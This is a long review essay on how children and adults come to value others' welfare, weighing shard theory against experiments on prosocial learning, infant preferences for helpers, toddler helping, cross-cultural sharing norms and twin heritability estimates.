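*Shard Theory*, an overview by a researcher who worked on the idea, says the theory makes several predictions about both artificial learners and people. AXRP (2023), a podcast that interviewed Pope, likewise describes the theory as being about what AI training and human learning within a lifetime have in common. The theory's predictions are easier to test in artificial learners than in children because researchers can control an artificial learner's whole reward history.

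One defender of shard theory predicted that people with similar brains but different experiences should have different values, and that people with different brains but similar rewards, abilities and experiences should have similar values. For example, people who have never been able to walk should have similar values whether the cause lies in the brain or the legs. Most theories that give learning a large role would predict much the same, so confirming these predictions would not favour shard theory in particular. A reader asked how many neurons a shard contains and whether neurons can move from one shard to another. Without answers, it is hard to say what would count as finding a shard in someone's brain.

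A 2024 review gave mixed support to shard theory as an account of humans. It supported the claim that context affects what people want, as decades of conditioning experiments suggest. But it noted that reward can make someone reach for a thing without forming any concept of it, and that people can deliberately direct their attention and override what reward has taught them. Shard theory can describe a dieter's resolve as one more shard, which prevails over the others because it plans further ahead. The review's objection was that if such shards reliably prevailed, nobody would find it hard to diet. According to the review, people also get most of the ideas behind their long-term plans from other people, not from their own rewards.

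### Learning what benefits someone else

In 2016 Patricia Lockwood and colleagues tested whether people learn from rewards that go to others. They asked people to choose repeatedly between two symbols, one of which was more likely to pay. The money went to the participant in some rounds, to a stranger in others, and to nobody in the rest. People learned to win money for the stranger, but more slowly than for themselves. Those who scored higher on empathy learned faster for the stranger. Part of the subgenual anterior cingulate, a brain region also linked to altruistic giving, signalled prediction errors only in the rounds played for the stranger.

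In *Ventromedial prefrontal cortex lesions disrupt learning to reward others*, Gueguen, Cutler and colleagues (2025) tested whether such learning requires this region, the lower middle part of the frontal lobes. They gave the same kind of task to 28 people with damage there, 21 with damage elsewhere and 124 with no damage. The better symbol paid off 75 per cent of the time and the worse one 25 per cent. Relative to their accuracy when nobody benefited, the 28 patients were less accurate when choosing for another person than either control group was. They also learned less from better-than-expected results for that person. Damage to the subgenual anterior cingulate was especially disruptive.

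The patients did not report less empathy than the others on a questionnaire. They may still have cared but had trouble learning how to help, or they may not have noticed a change in themselves. The damage also reduced the usual advantage of learning for oneself, so it did not affect kindness alone.

The relationship between empathy and learning is more complicated than the 2016 result suggests. *Increased Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Activity in Adolescence Benefits Prosocial Reinforcement Learning* reports that people who were better at understanding others' feelings tended to win more for them (a correlation of 0.30) but to have lower learning rates (−0.26). Both can be true because a slow learner, who draws on many past results, can make better choices than someone who reacts strongly to the latest one. If a symbol gives a reward 75 per cent of the time and someone has learned to expect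 0.75, one unlucky result lowers the estimate to 0.375 at a learning rate of 0.5, but only to 0.675 at a rate of 0.1.

When people choose for someone else, their planning seems to suffer more than their simple reward learning. In *Deciding for others diminishes model-based decision-making but depends on individual prosociality*, people relied on past rewards about as much as when choosing for themselves, though they updated their expectations more slowly. They made less use of their knowledge of how the task worked, but this difference was smaller among people who were more willing to share in a separate measure. Perhaps people are less willing to make the effort to plan for a stranger.

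A wish for approval could also explain some learning on behalf of others. In *Social observation differentially affects prosocial learning of selfish and prosocial people*, Kim, Kim and Kim (2025) assigned 102 people to learn with or without someone watching. Being watched affected selfish and prosocial people differently. Earlier studies had found that people with a strong tendency to be generous hardly changed their decisions when watched, as we would expect if they mostly wanted to help and others mostly wanted to look helpful. Gueguen and colleagues reduced the possible influence of wanting approval by telling participants that the other player did not know about the extra money, though the experimenters still knew.

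These experiments are weaker evidence about how people come to care about others. The participants were adults or adolescents, and the researchers told them who would get the money. The participants had to learn which symbol earned money, not whether a stranger's gain was worth having. In shard theory's terms, they already had the relevant shard and were learning how to act on it. To study how the shard forms, researchers would have to follow children who did not yet care about some group of people and find out what led them to care.

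### Taking on other people's values

The juice story concerns a baby's own rewards. Pope and Turner say much less about imitation, language and moral reasoning, which may be the source of many adult values.

Rigoli proposes that children can acquire a value by watching what someone else pursues, without any reward at the time. He calls this imitative incentive learning, where an incentive is an outcome that a person seeks or avoids for itself. His best evidence is an experiment by Douglas Greer and Jessica Singer-Dudek (2008) with children aged three to five. At first, receiving a plastic disc for correct answers did not improve the children's performance. Then they saw other children receive discs, but couldn't see what those children had done to get them. Afterwards, the discs did improve their performance on a different task.

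The children had come to want the discs by watching others, although they had never exchanged one for anything. Rigoli concludes that they wanted the discs for their own sake. But they might have wanted to join in, or not to miss out, or might have thought a disc meant that an adult was pleased. In any of these cases, the disc would be a means to something else, or a learned reinforcer built on social reward. It would help to know whether children still worked for discs when alone and sure nobody would find out.

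Other evidence has similar problems. In 2015 Mona Garvert and colleagues had people choose for someone else between smaller, earlier payments and larger, later ones, learning that person's preferences from feedback. Afterwards, the choices they made for themselves had moved closer to that person's. Rigoli points out that the feedback could have acted as approval, so ordinary reward learning might explain the change.

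People can also learn from others how strongly to react to someone's pain. According to *The social transmission of empathy relies on observational reinforcement learning*, people who observed others with high or low empathy shifted their own empathy ratings in the same direction. The size of the shift depended on how far the others' reactions differed from what the observer expected. Observation also changed how the anterior insula, a region involved in empathy, processed another person's pain. The shift therefore probably went beyond what people were willing to report, although it doesn't show that they would have helped more.

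Concepts such as generosity are harder to learn this way, because there is no single thing to see or want. Rigoli suggests that the brain may generalise from concrete cases. Someone who has learned to value attending religious services, wearing traditional clothes and obeying her parents might infer that she values tradition, and apply this to new situations. The girl might similarly come to value kindness by generalising from hugging her brother, sharing her sweets and feeding a stray cat. Rigoli says this idea is speculative and untested.

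In 2023 Beren Millidge, a researcher in neuroscience and machine learning, gave language a much larger part, arguing that human values are mainly verbal concepts that people absorb from their culture through predictive learning. A child hears "generous" near words such as "good" and "kind", and "greedy" near words such as "bad". She learns these associations because they help her predict what people will say. Rewards need to attach to only a few central concepts, and the feeling then spreads to related ones. Millidge thought this could explain why people's opinions on logically separate political questions tend to go together. If the same people always defend two policies, someone who likes one will begin to like the other. He also thought culture matters most when people are comfortable, because the need for food and safety then gives little guidance about what to do.

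A critic replied that evolution must also have given people drives for things like status, which are active in comfortable lives too. The critic suggested that what Millidge called verbal values might be ways of expressing these drives. Millidge largely accepted that such drives matter, but said they work through local ideas. People everywhere may want status, but whether they seek it through piety or money depends on what their neighbours admire.

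Byrnes took a similar view in a debate about imitation. People imitate others, he argued, either because someone has shown them how to get something they already want or because they admire the person. Both depend on motives that culture did not create. His opponent had suggested that children might absorb kindness as they absorb basic assumptions about the world, by growing up among people who take it for granted. Byrnes answered that being mean occurs to people in every society, so every child knows about both kindness and meanness, and something else must make kindness more attractive.

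Absorption alone seems insufficient to explain how a child acquires values, because predictive learning can teach her exactly what "cruel" means and how people react to cruelty without making her averse to being cruel. But it doesn't follow that each value needs much reward of its own. If the wish for approval first attaches to being a good person, she can then learn most of what a good person does from her culture.

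### How an argument can change a value

Some people become vegetarians after reading a book, although nobody rewards them for it and they may enjoy their meals less. If values come from past rewards, an argument must be able to change the effect of those rewards without providing new ones.

There is some evidence that arguments change behaviour. In a 2020 study by Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer, more than 1,300 students in philosophy classes discussed either the ethics of eating meat or charitable giving. Afterwards, the share of campus meals with meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent among students who had discussed eating meat, and stayed at 52 per cent among the others. Most students bought their lunches well away from the instructor, so a wish to impress someone probably explains little of the drop.

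The simplest way for an argument to have this effect is to correct a belief, which changes a person's plans without changing her values. A student who already dislikes causing pain may stop buying bacon when she learns how farms treat pigs, just as a rat with little training stops pressing a lever once the food makes it ill.

An argument can also lead someone to apply an existing value to a new case. Singer's pond argument does this by making a distant child seem more like a near one. Suppose "a child is in danger" adds 0.4 to the appeal of helping, "she is right in front of me" adds 0.6, and the cost subtracts 0.7. Someone will help at the pond (0.4 + 0.6 − 0.7 = 0.3) but won't give to charity (0.4 − 0.7 = −0.3). If the argument leads them to picture the distant child so clearly that "she is right in front of me" becomes active at 60 per cent of its usual strength, the total is 0.4 + 0.36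 − 0.7 = 0.06, and they give. They have learned nothing new from reward, and the effect may be gone by the next day.

For the change to last, thinking about the child has to alter what the brain has learned, and imagination could do this. If picturing her rescue is slightly rewarding, as Byrnes's predictors would allow, the brain can use the temporal-difference rule to learn from the imagined rescue much as it would from a real one. Computer scientists have trained artificial learners on simulated experiences like this since about 1990. Imagined approval could have the same effect, because someone who thinks of herself as fair may feel uncomfortable when she notices that she treats two similar children differently.

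On this account, an argument can change a person's values only by building on a concern they already have. Someone who felt nothing for the drowning child in Singer's pond example could follow every step of his reasoning, agree that distance makes no difference, and conclude that neither that child nor a distant one matters.

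## What does childhood experience add?

Moral arguments build on a concern for others that usually begins early in life. If people inherit a motive to help, it should appear before anyone has rewarded the child for helping, and in children with very different upbringings. If reward builds the motive, a child's helpfulness should depend on how people have responded to it. Both could be true, perhaps at different ages or for different kinds of helping.

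### Do babies prefer helpers?

Newborns can't help anyone, so psychologists have looked for the beginnings of kindness in how they react to others. *Human newborns spontaneously attend to prosocial interactions* (Geraci, Surian and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier findings that newborns become more upset when they hear another newborn cry than when they hear their own cry. That may be a primitive form of sympathy, but an unfamiliar cry could also be more disturbing than a familiar one.

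The best-known experiments test whether babies like those who help. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed infants a wooden shape with eyes that tried to climb a hill and kept slipping back. A second shape pushed it up from below, and a third pushed it down from above. When an experimenter held out the helper and the hinderer, nearly all the infants reached for the helper. The infants had no preference when the shapes pushed an object that had no eyes and never moved by itself, so they did not simply like upward pushes.

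Damian Scarf and colleagues suggested a simpler explanation in 2012. The climber bounced when it reached the top, and in their experiments infants chose whichever shape had appeared with the bouncing. Hamlin (2015) tested the two explanations against each other in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants* and found that the preference depended on whether the climber looked toward the top of the hill, which showed its goal.

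Other laboratories have had trouble repeating the original result. *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers* (Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues, 2015) reports two attempts to repeat a later version of the experiment, in which a puppet wants to open a box. When that version was first run, 75 per cent of nine-month-olds chose the helper. *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?* (Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone, 2020) describes a repeat of the hill experiment, done with detailed advice from Hamlin. Hamlin also took part in the largest attempt, ManyBabies 4, in which 37 laboratories on five continents tested 1,018 infants and included 567 in the analysis.

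She also worked with Geraci and colleagues, who adapted the hill for babies about five days old. The babies saw two looping films side by side. In each, a faceless grey ball twice moved a little way up a slope and slid back. A second ball then pushed it to the top in one film and to the bottom in the other. The researchers measured how long each baby looked at each film.

| Study | Infants | Result |
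|---|---|---|
| Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom, 2007 | 12 aged six months and 16 aged ten months | All 12 and 14 of the 16 reached for the helper |
| Salvadori and colleagues | Two groups aged nine months | 62.5% and 50% reached for the helper |
| Schlingloff and colleagues | 32 aged 14 to 16 months | 16 reached for the helper |
| ManyBabies 4 | 567 aged 5.5 to 10.5 months, in two conditions | 49% reached for the helper |
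| Geraci and colleagues | Two groups of 18 newborns | 14 in each group looked longer at the helping |

In the second condition of ManyBabies 4, the shapes pushed a lifeless object, and 56 per cent of infants chose the one that pushed it up. Neither this figure nor the one from the first condition differed reliably from chance. Each condition included roughly half the infants, which gives a margin of error of about six percentage points. The result is therefore hard to reconcile with Francesco Margoni and Luca Surian's estimate, based on earlier studies, that two in three infants prefer the helper. *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, the project's report, concludes that the preference in the hill experiment is weaker than researchers had thought, does not exist, or develops later.

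That conclusion covers one scene and one way of measuring preference. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* reports that infants preferred to look at the helper in a different scene, involving a ball, and suggests that looking may be a more sensitive measure than reaching. A baby reaches only once, and may do so for reasons unrelated to helping. In *Friend or Foe?*, Buon, Jacob and colleagues (2014) used two human actors. One comforted a person and harmed an object, and the other harmed the person and comforted the object. Both ten-month-olds and 29-month-olds preferred the actor who comforted the person, although the two actors made the same movements.

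The newborn study is the strongest evidence for an inherited preference, because five days leave almost no time to learn what helping is. The babies watched the helping for about 46 seconds in total and the hindering for about 30. Another group of babies showed no overall preference when the first ball was lifeless. Geraci and colleagues repeated the helping experiment with new babies and got nearly the same result, but could not repeat the version with the lifeless ball because Geraci was moving to another university and would lose access to newborns.

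The comparison with the lifeless ball does not rule out a simpler explanation, that newborns prefer to watch things move in the same direction. In the helping film, both balls travel up the slope, while in the hindering film one moves up and the other pushes it down. Newborns with this preference would look longer at the helping film, but would have no such reason to choose when one ball doesn't move on its own. Geraci and colleagues accept that the newborns may have responded to this alignment rather than to anything moral. It is also odd that newborns should have a preference that hundreds of older infants did not show. The preference might fade, as the newborn tendency to follow faces does in the second month, but it would be sensible to check whether another laboratory can replicate the finding before explaining why the preference disappears.

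Even a well-established preference for helpers would not be kindness, because an infant can like helpers without wanting to help anyone. Selfish people also do better in helpful company. The preference could still contribute to kindness later by drawing children toward people who treat others well.

### Toddlers who help strangers

The evidence is better for children old enough to help others. In 2006 Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello gave 24 children aged 18 months a chance to help an unfamiliar adult with small problems. For example, the adult dropped a clothes peg while hanging up washing and couldn't reach it, or walked into the closed doors of a cabinet with his arms full. Twenty-two children helped at least once, usually within ten seconds, before the adult had looked at them or mentioned the problem. They seldom returned a peg that the adult had thrown down on purpose, so they weren't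 just fetching whatever fell.

*Prosocial and Aggressive Behavior* points out that the adult did not praise or reward the children for helping, and infants as young as 14 months have helped in similar experiments. Young children also help outside Western cities. *Evidence for proactive and reactive helping in two- to five-year-olds* found that children in a small rural society helped both with and without cues from the person in need, but it did not establish whether they develop this behavior in the same way as children elsewhere.

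This evidence suggests that helping needs no reward at the time, but it is weaker evidence about the role of earlier rewards. Suppose a child hands things to her parents five times a day from her first birthday. By 18 months she has done so about 900 times, and if even a fifth of those occasions brought a smile or a thank you, she has been rewarded 180 times. These figures are invented, but they show how a child who helps without reward in a laboratory may still have often been rewarded for helping at home.

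Some toddlers help others even when it means giving up something they want. *Altruistic food sharing behavior by human infants after a hunger manipulation* describes experiments in which an adult dropped pieces of fruit and reached for them as if begging. The infants were 19 months old, and in one of the two experiments they were due for a meal. Of the 48 infants who saw the adult beg, 23 handed over some fruit, and ten of those did so every time, although the adult never gave anything back. The infants therefore didn't need a direct exchange to share. But babies and parents often pass things back and forth in play, and the researchers accept that this earlier experience may have contributed.

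In 2012 Robert Hepach and colleagues studied what two-year-olds want when they help by measuring their pupils, which widen when a child is aroused or interested. The children's pupils were about equally wide whether they or someone else had helped an adult, but wider if nobody had. Perhaps the children cared about the adult getting what he needed, not about getting credit, which would come close to kindness as defined here. *From action to ethics* discusses this result and defends the view that such concern develops through children's dealings with other people. The result is compatible with that view, since by the age of two a child could have learned to want others to succeed. But the children's pupils may instead have stayed wide because an unfinished event is more interesting than a finished one.

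### Why a reward can make toddlers less helpful

In a 2008 study by Warneken and Tomasello, some 20-month-olds received a material reward each time they helped, others received praise, and the rest received no response. When the rewards and praise stopped, the children who had received material rewards helped less than the other two groups. According to *Preschoolers' Helping Motivations*, rewards had a similar effect on three-year-olds' sharing.

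This is a problem for the simplest reinforcement account. Suppose seeing an adult succeed is worth 0.5 to a child, and a toy is worth 1. A child who never gets a toy learns to expect 0.5 from helping. A child who gets a toy each time learns to expect up to 1.5, and when the toys stop, her expectation falls back to 0.5. Under the temporal-difference rule, she should help more than the other child at first and about as much later, but never less.

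Psychologists call the actual result overjustification. In 1973 Mark Lepper and colleagues found that nursery children who had drawn pictures for a promised certificate later spent less of their free time drawing. The usual explanation is that the children concluded they had been drawing for the certificate. But a 20-month-old may not reason about her own motives, so we should ask whether learning theory can explain the result without assuming such reasoning.

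The toddlers may have helped less because they were disappointed. In 1942 Leo Crespi reported that rats switched from a large food reward to a small one ran toward the food more slowly than rats that had always received the small one. A drop in reward can therefore push behaviour below its usual level, at least for a while. If so, the toddlers' helping should recover, and testing the same children a week later would show whether it does.

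The toy may also have changed what the children were learning. A child who expects a toy will probably think about the toy as she picks up the peg, so the reward strengthens "do this to get a toy" more than "get him his peg". Once the toys stop, the first plan has no point. Shard theory could explain the result this way.

*Preschoolers' Helping Motivations* describes an experiment in which more four- and five-year-olds helped after an adult promised them a reward. The reward was still on offer when the researchers measured helping, whereas the toddlers' rewards had ended. People may do something more while a reward is on offer and be less interested in doing it afterwards.

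The 2008 experiment is good evidence that toddlers don't help mainly to get things. It is much weaker evidence that they help without any reward, because toys reduced their helping but praise did not, and the children who got no response still saw the adult succeed. Most help at home brings social rewards like praise or seeing someone succeed, so a reinforcement account has to rely on these rewards to explain helping.

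### Encouragement and a few minutes of play

In 2017 Audun Dahl and colleagues tested directly whether social rewards increase helping. They gave 69 infants aged 13 to 18 months a series of simple chances to help an adult, who encouraged and praised half of the infants but not the other half. Among those under 15 months, the encouraged infants helped twice as often as the others, and they continued to help more on several later trials without encouragement. The older infants helped about as much with encouragement as without it.

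The age difference may reconcile this experiment with one from 2013, in which Warneken and Tomasello reported that two-year-olds helped just as much when their parents were absent as when they were present, and that encouragement from parents made no difference. Encouragement may matter most when helping is new, and much less once a child knows how to help and likes doing it.

It isn't clear which part of the encouragement worked. Praise after an act can reinforce it, but by asking "Can you get it for me?" beforehand, the adult also tells the infant what they want. Understanding what the adult wants may be the harder part at 13 months. An experiment that gave some infants only the request and others only the praise would separate the effect of teaching from that of reward.

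Experimenters usually play with a child before testing whether she will help, often by taking turns with a toy. Rodolfo Cortes Barragan and Carol Dweck suspected that this play affected the results, and they tested the idea in 2014. An adult either rolled a ball back and forth with a one- or two-year-old or played alongside the child with a separate ball, chatting in a friendly way in both cases. The children who had taken turns were much more likely to hand over things the adult couldn't reach. In a second experiment, taking turns with one adult made children more willing to help another.

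Nobody had rewarded these children for helping, since they had not yet helped. The game seems to have changed how they felt about the adult, or what they expected people to do for one another. In Byrnes's proposal, the game could have led the child to see the adult more as a "friend", which would make his success more rewarding to the child. An inherited circuit would then produce more helping because of the game.

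Other kinds of shared activity have similar effects. In 2014 Laura Cirelli and colleagues had 14-month-olds bounced to music while an adult facing them bounced either in time with them or out of time. The infants who moved in time with the adult handed back more of the objects she dropped. This supports the general idea but does not replicate the ball game. That game would be worth repeating in other laboratories, particularly to check the result with a second adult, which suggests that being treated well by one person can increase kindness to others.

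### What happens at home

Laboratory findings on encouragement are relevant to family life because relatives also encourage children's help at home. Dahl (2015) observed families with children in their second year and found that the children often joined in everyday tasks, and that relatives commonly encouraged, thanked or praised them. *Better Language — Faster Helper* cites evidence that one-year-olds who received more encouragement and social reward for helping were later more inclined to help their parents. *Early social-cognitive development as a dynamic developmental system* also links caregivers' encouragement and praise early in the second year to helping both then and later.

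Parents can get children to help without praising them. *Helping Infants to Help* studied mothers and their 16- to 22-month-old infants in Britain and in urban and rural Uganda. Some mothers used assertive scaffolding, which means giving firm instructions rather than asking and explaining. In all three places, infants whose mothers did this more also spontaneously helped more. Rural Ugandan infants helped the most. In Britain, asking and explaining did not predict whether infants helped on request.

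Different upbringings can lead to the same behaviour. A British child may get thanks for carrying a cup to the kitchen, and a Ugandan child may have a regular chore. Both practise helping and see that it is useful. This makes it harder to test an account that explains helping by reward, because its supporters would have to say in advance which experiences can replace praise.

How parents respond when a child hurts someone may matter as well. In 1979 Carolyn Zahn-Waxler, Marian Radke-Yarrow and Robert King reported that toddlers were more likely to comfort others if their mothers explained, with some feeling, what the child had done to the victim. "Don't pull Amy's hair, it hurts her" gives the child a reason to stop and draws the child's attention to Amy's pain. Celia Brownell and colleagues found in 2013 that toddlers helped and shared more if their parents asked them to name and explain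 the feelings of characters in picture books. The parents' own comments about feelings did not predict helping or sharing.

These are correlations, so they don't establish cause. A parent may explain more to a child who already listens, and very caring parents may pass on genes that make their children caring too.

Experiments give better evidence about the effects of different kinds of praise. In 1980 Joan Grusec and Erica Redler had children give away some of their winnings from a game. They told some children that this was a nice thing to do, and others that they were the kind of people who like to help. Eight-year-olds praised for their character were more generous later, in different situations. Both kinds of praise had this wider effect on ten-year-olds, and neither did on five-year-olds. Praise of character may work by connecting kindness to a child's idea of herself, which may not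 yet be stable at five. Imagined approval could then motivate her when nobody is there to praise her.

This kind of praise has a disadvantage. In a 2020 study by Emily Foster-Hanson and colleagues, an adult asked some four- and five-year-olds to "be helpers" and others "to help". After the children ran into difficulties while helping, those asked to "be helpers" were less willing to continue with demanding tasks, perhaps because they took failing to mean that they weren't helpers.

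### Siblings and friends

Siblings give children constant practice with other people's feelings. In 2019, Marc Jambon and colleagues reported on 452 pairs of Canadian siblings they had visited twice, 18 months apart. At each visit, an adult pretended to be hurt or upset. Children whose sibling showed more concern at the first visit tended to become more concerned themselves by the second, whether they were the older or the younger of the pair. The girl in the example may therefore owe some of her concern to the brother she comforts. Shared genes or a shared home might still explain the result, but that is less likely than it would be with a single visit, because the study followed change over time.

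Other children also reward and discourage kindness. *Preschool Children's Behavioral Tendency toward Social Indirect Reciprocity* describes observations of five- and six-year-olds at preschool. Children who had just seen one child be kind to another were friendlier and more helpful to the kind child than they were at other times. A kind child at this age can therefore benefit even if the child she helped does nothing in return.

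Some children seem to understand that sharing is partly a way to get something. In *Five-Year-Old Preschoolers’ Sharing is Influenced by Anticipated Reciprocation*, five-year-olds shared more when their partner would be able to give something back, and more still when the partner had something they particularly wanted. Messer, Burgess and colleagues (2017), in *Young children display an increase in prosocial donating*, found that children of about six became more generous after a selfish partner became more generous.

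*Giving Is Nicer than Taking* describes an experiment in which a puppet sometimes gave gummy bears to a child and sometimes took them away. Three- and five-year-olds treated the puppet more generously if it had given, even when they ended up with the same number of sweets. They appear to have cared whether the puppet was being friendly as well as how many sweets they had, which matters if children's sympathy depends on whom they see as a friend.

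### When do children follow local norms?

Children first help in ways that require little sacrifice. *Varieties of Young Children's Prosocial Behavior in Zambia* notes that by the third year, children can help with tasks, comfort people and share, but giving up something they want generally comes last. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* describes young children as markedly selfish with resources until they learn the norms around them. Toddlers' willingness to pick up pegs for strangers does not refute this, because it requires almost no sacrifice.

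Cross-cultural studies can separate the two kinds of help. House, Silk and colleagues (2013), in *Ontogeny of prosocial behavior across diverse societies*, tested 326 children aged 3 to 14 in six societies, including Aka foragers in Central Africa, Himba herders in Namibia and families in Los Angeles. In one game, the child got one food reward either way and chose whether another child also got one. In the other, the child could keep two rewards or give one of them to the other child. For comparison, the children also made the same choices with no other child there to receive the food.

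When children could give without losing anything, they became more generous with age in all six societies, and a single age curve fit the data about as well as a separate curve for each society. When giving meant losing a reward, children in every society became less generous until middle childhood. After that the societies diverged, as children moved toward what adults in their own society did. A shared motive may therefore lead children to benefit others when they lose nothing by it, while local experience increasingly determines how much they will give up.

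Children chose the equal division at their own expense 34 per cent of the time when another child was present, and 22 per cent of the time in the comparison condition, when nobody could benefit. Some choices that look generous must therefore have had other causes, such as confusion or a liking for one of each.

House, Kanngiesser and colleagues later studied norms more directly in *Universal norm psychology leads to societal diversity in prosocial behaviour and development* (2019). They had 833 children aged 4 to 17 in eight societies choose between keeping two rewards and sharing them equally with an anonymous child who was not there. Before choosing, the children watched a video in which a local adult said, depending on the group, that sharing was right and keeping both rewards was wrong, that the reverse was true, or that either choice was fine.

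The children responded to what the adult said. The researchers estimate that a child with a 30 per cent chance of sharing after the neutral video would have about a 65 per cent chance after the generous one and a 13 per cent chance after the selfish one. The effect of the generous video became reliable at about age six or seven overall, but by about age four in Berlin and Phoenix. At about age eight, children who saw the neutral video began to make choices like those of local adults, and the resemblance became reliable from about nine or ten.

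House and colleagues conclude that children everywhere develop a similar readiness to follow norms, and that they come to behave differently because their societies' norms differ. The age pattern fits this conclusion, but the researchers compared children of different ages instead of following the same children, and eight societies is a small sample for studying how societies differ. They also could not tell whether children were following what adults do or what adults think is right. In the 2019 study, costly sharing did not fall and then rise with age as it had in the 2013 study, perhaps because the recipient was no longer sitting in front of the child.

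The selfish video is the most useful part of the experiment for understanding kindness. If an adult can make children less generous by saying that selfishness is right, then following a norm is different from caring about the recipient. A child who shares because people around her do may come to care about the people she shares with, but these games can't show whether this happens.

Norms also seem to affect some parts of fairness more than others. Blake, McAuliffe and colleagues (2015) tested 866 pairs of children in seven societies. By middle childhood, children in all seven turned down offers that gave them less than their partner. Only in the United States, Canada and Uganda did older children also turn down offers that gave them more. Callaghan (2018) reviews such research and finds the same general pattern, in which early prosocial behaviour is similar across cultures and sharing that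 leaves the child with less diverges around middle childhood.

Major events at this age may have lasting effects. House and colleagues cite a study of people who had lived through civil war. Those who had been between 7 and 12 at the time made more equal choices in games where sharing left them with less, and this effect seemed to persist into adulthood. Those who had been between 3 and 6 did not show the effect. War changes many things in a child's life at once, so the study is better evidence that middle childhood is a sensitive period than it is evidence of which experiences matter.

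### From first help to local norms

The timeline includes only experiences that plausibly cause helping or sharing, rather than everything that accompanies these behaviours. Most of the experiments measured effects within minutes, so they show what can change a child's behaviour more clearly than what forms a lasting value.

| Age | Experience | Effect | Strength of the evidence as to cause |
|---|---|---|---|
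| 13 to 14 months | Encouragement and praise for helping | Infants help about twice as often | Good for the short term, from an experiment |
| 14 months to 2 years | Taking turns or moving in time with an adult | More help for that adult, and sometimes for another | Good for the short term, from small experiments |
| 18 months onward | A sibling who shows concern | Relatively greater concern 18 months later | Moderate, from families followed over time |
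| 20 months to 3 years | Material rewards that then stop | Less helping or sharing | Good for the short term, from experiments |
| 3 to 6 years | Generous or friendly treatment by a partner | More generosity in return | Good for the short term, from experiments |
| 4 to 7 years onward | An adult who says what is right | More sharing, or less if the adult approves of selfishness | Good for the short term, from an experiment in six societies |
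| About 8 years | Praise for being a helpful person | More generosity in new situations | Moderate, from an older experiment |
| 8 to 10 years onward | Living among people with particular norms of sharing | Costly sharing comes to resemble that of local adults | Moderate, from comparisons between societies |

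## What do twins, early neglect and brain injury show?

People differ in larger and longer-lasting ways than an experimenter can produce in a laboratory visit. They have different genes, and a few spent their first years in an orphanage or lost part of the brain in infancy. A correct account of kindness should predict how each of these differences affects how much people care about others.

### What heritability measures

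Heritability is a ratio of variances, where variance is a measure of how much people differ:

heritability = variance due to genetic differences / total variance

A heritability estimate applies to a particular population at a particular time. If the heritability of kindness is 60 per cent, genetic differences account for 60 per cent of the variation in kindness between people, but this does not mean that 60 per cent of any one person's kindness comes from genes. Genes cause people to grow two hands, for example, but the number of hands has low heritability because most people with only one hand lost the other in an accident.

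Researchers usually estimate heritability by comparing identical twins, who share virtually all their DNA, with fraternal twins, who share on average half of the genetic variants that differ between people. Let *A* be the share of the variance that comes from genes, *C* the share from the environment that twins have in common, and *E* everything else, including measurement error. In the simplest model, the correlations between identical (MZ) and fraternal (DZ) twins are

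*r*MZ = *A* + *C*

*r*DZ = *A*/2 + *C*

Subtracting the second from the first gives *A* = 2(*r*MZ − *r*DZ).

In *The prosocial personality and its facets*, Knafo-Noam, Uzefovsky and colleagues (2015) asked Israeli mothers about their seven-year-old twins. The genetic analysis included 57 identical pairs and 108 same-sex fraternal pairs. Their "kindness" scale had three items about positive feelings toward others, so it is narrower than kindness as defined here. Twins' scores on this scale correlated at 0.81 for identical pairs and 0.60 for fraternal pairs. This gives *A* = 2(0.81 − 0.60) = 0.42, *C* = 0.81 − 0.42 = 0.39 and *E* = 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. A fuller statistical model gave similar figures of 47, 35 and 18 per cent respectively.

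The formula gives impossible results for some of the scales. For empathic concern, which covers how children react to someone in distress, the correlations were 0.78 for identical twins and 0.20 for fraternal twins, so *A* would be 1.16, but a share of the variance cannot exceed 1. For sharing and for helping, *A* would be 1.06. With so few twins, chance alone can shift the correlations considerably. Mothers may also exaggerate the differences between fraternal twins, or some genes may have an effect only in combination, which would make fraternal twins less than half as similar as identical ones. In the fuller model, the heritability of empathic concern is 76 per cent, and that of whatever the five scales have in common is 69 per cent.

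### Estimates for helping and for personal values

Estimates vary with how researchers measure prosocial behaviour. Knafo and Plomin (2006), in *Prosocial behavior from early to middle childhood*, used parents' ratings of 9,424 pairs of twins at several ages. *Genetic and environmental contributions to prosocial behaviour* also relied on parents, in South Korea. *Genetic and environmental influences on structure of the social brain in childhood* cites an experiment in which researchers observed whether children made up for another player's bad treatment in a game. *Oxytocin and Vasopressin Receptor Gene Polymorphisms* describes studies of a trust game, in which people decide how much money to give a stranger who may return some of it.

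| Measure | Age | Heritability | Shared environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents' ratings, Knafo and Plomin | 2 | 32% | 47% |
| Parents' ratings, Knafo and Plomin | 7 | 61% | 3% |
| Parents' ratings, South Korea | 2 to 9 | 55% | Not significant |
| Making up for another player's bad treatment | 7 to 9 | Not significant | Not significant |
| Trust game, United States | Adults | 10% | Not given |
| Trust game, Sweden | Adults | 20% | Not given |

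The low figures for games may partly reflect measurement error. If the heritability of a general tendency to trust people is 60 per cent, but only a third of the variation in a single game's results comes from that tendency, the heritability estimated from the game will be 20 per cent. The figures based on parents' ratings could also be too high, since parents may think identical twins are more alike than they are.

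Observing children directly avoids that problem. In *The Developmental Origins of a Disposition Toward Empathy*, Knafo, Zahn-Waxler and colleagues had mothers and experimenters pretend to be in pain in front of 409 twin pairs between the ages of 14 and 36 months. Here too, genetic effects grew with age and shared-environment effects shrank.

Twin estimates also tend to be much higher than estimates from DNA. For children's behavioural problems, *Twin heritability models can tell you whatever you want to hear*, a newsletter critical of twin studies, gives a heritability of 58 per cent from twins and 6 per cent from genome-wide data. The DNA methods miss some genetic influence because they mostly detect common variants. But twin estimates can be too high if identical twins have more similar experiences than fraternal twins. The true figure could be well below the twin estimate but still well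 above zero.

Psychologists have also studied the heritability of "personal values", meaning broad goals that people rate as important to them. This is wider than the sense of "value" used here, because someone may sincerely rate helping others as important but rarely do it. The category closest to kindness is "self-transcendence", which includes concern for the people one knows and for people in general. Uzefovsky, Döring and Knafo-Noam (2015), in *Values in Middle Childhood*, had 174 pairs of seven-year-old twins sort 20 cartoons by how important they found the goals shown. Heritability was 29 per cent for self-transcendence and zero for openness to change, which includes valuing excitement and independence.

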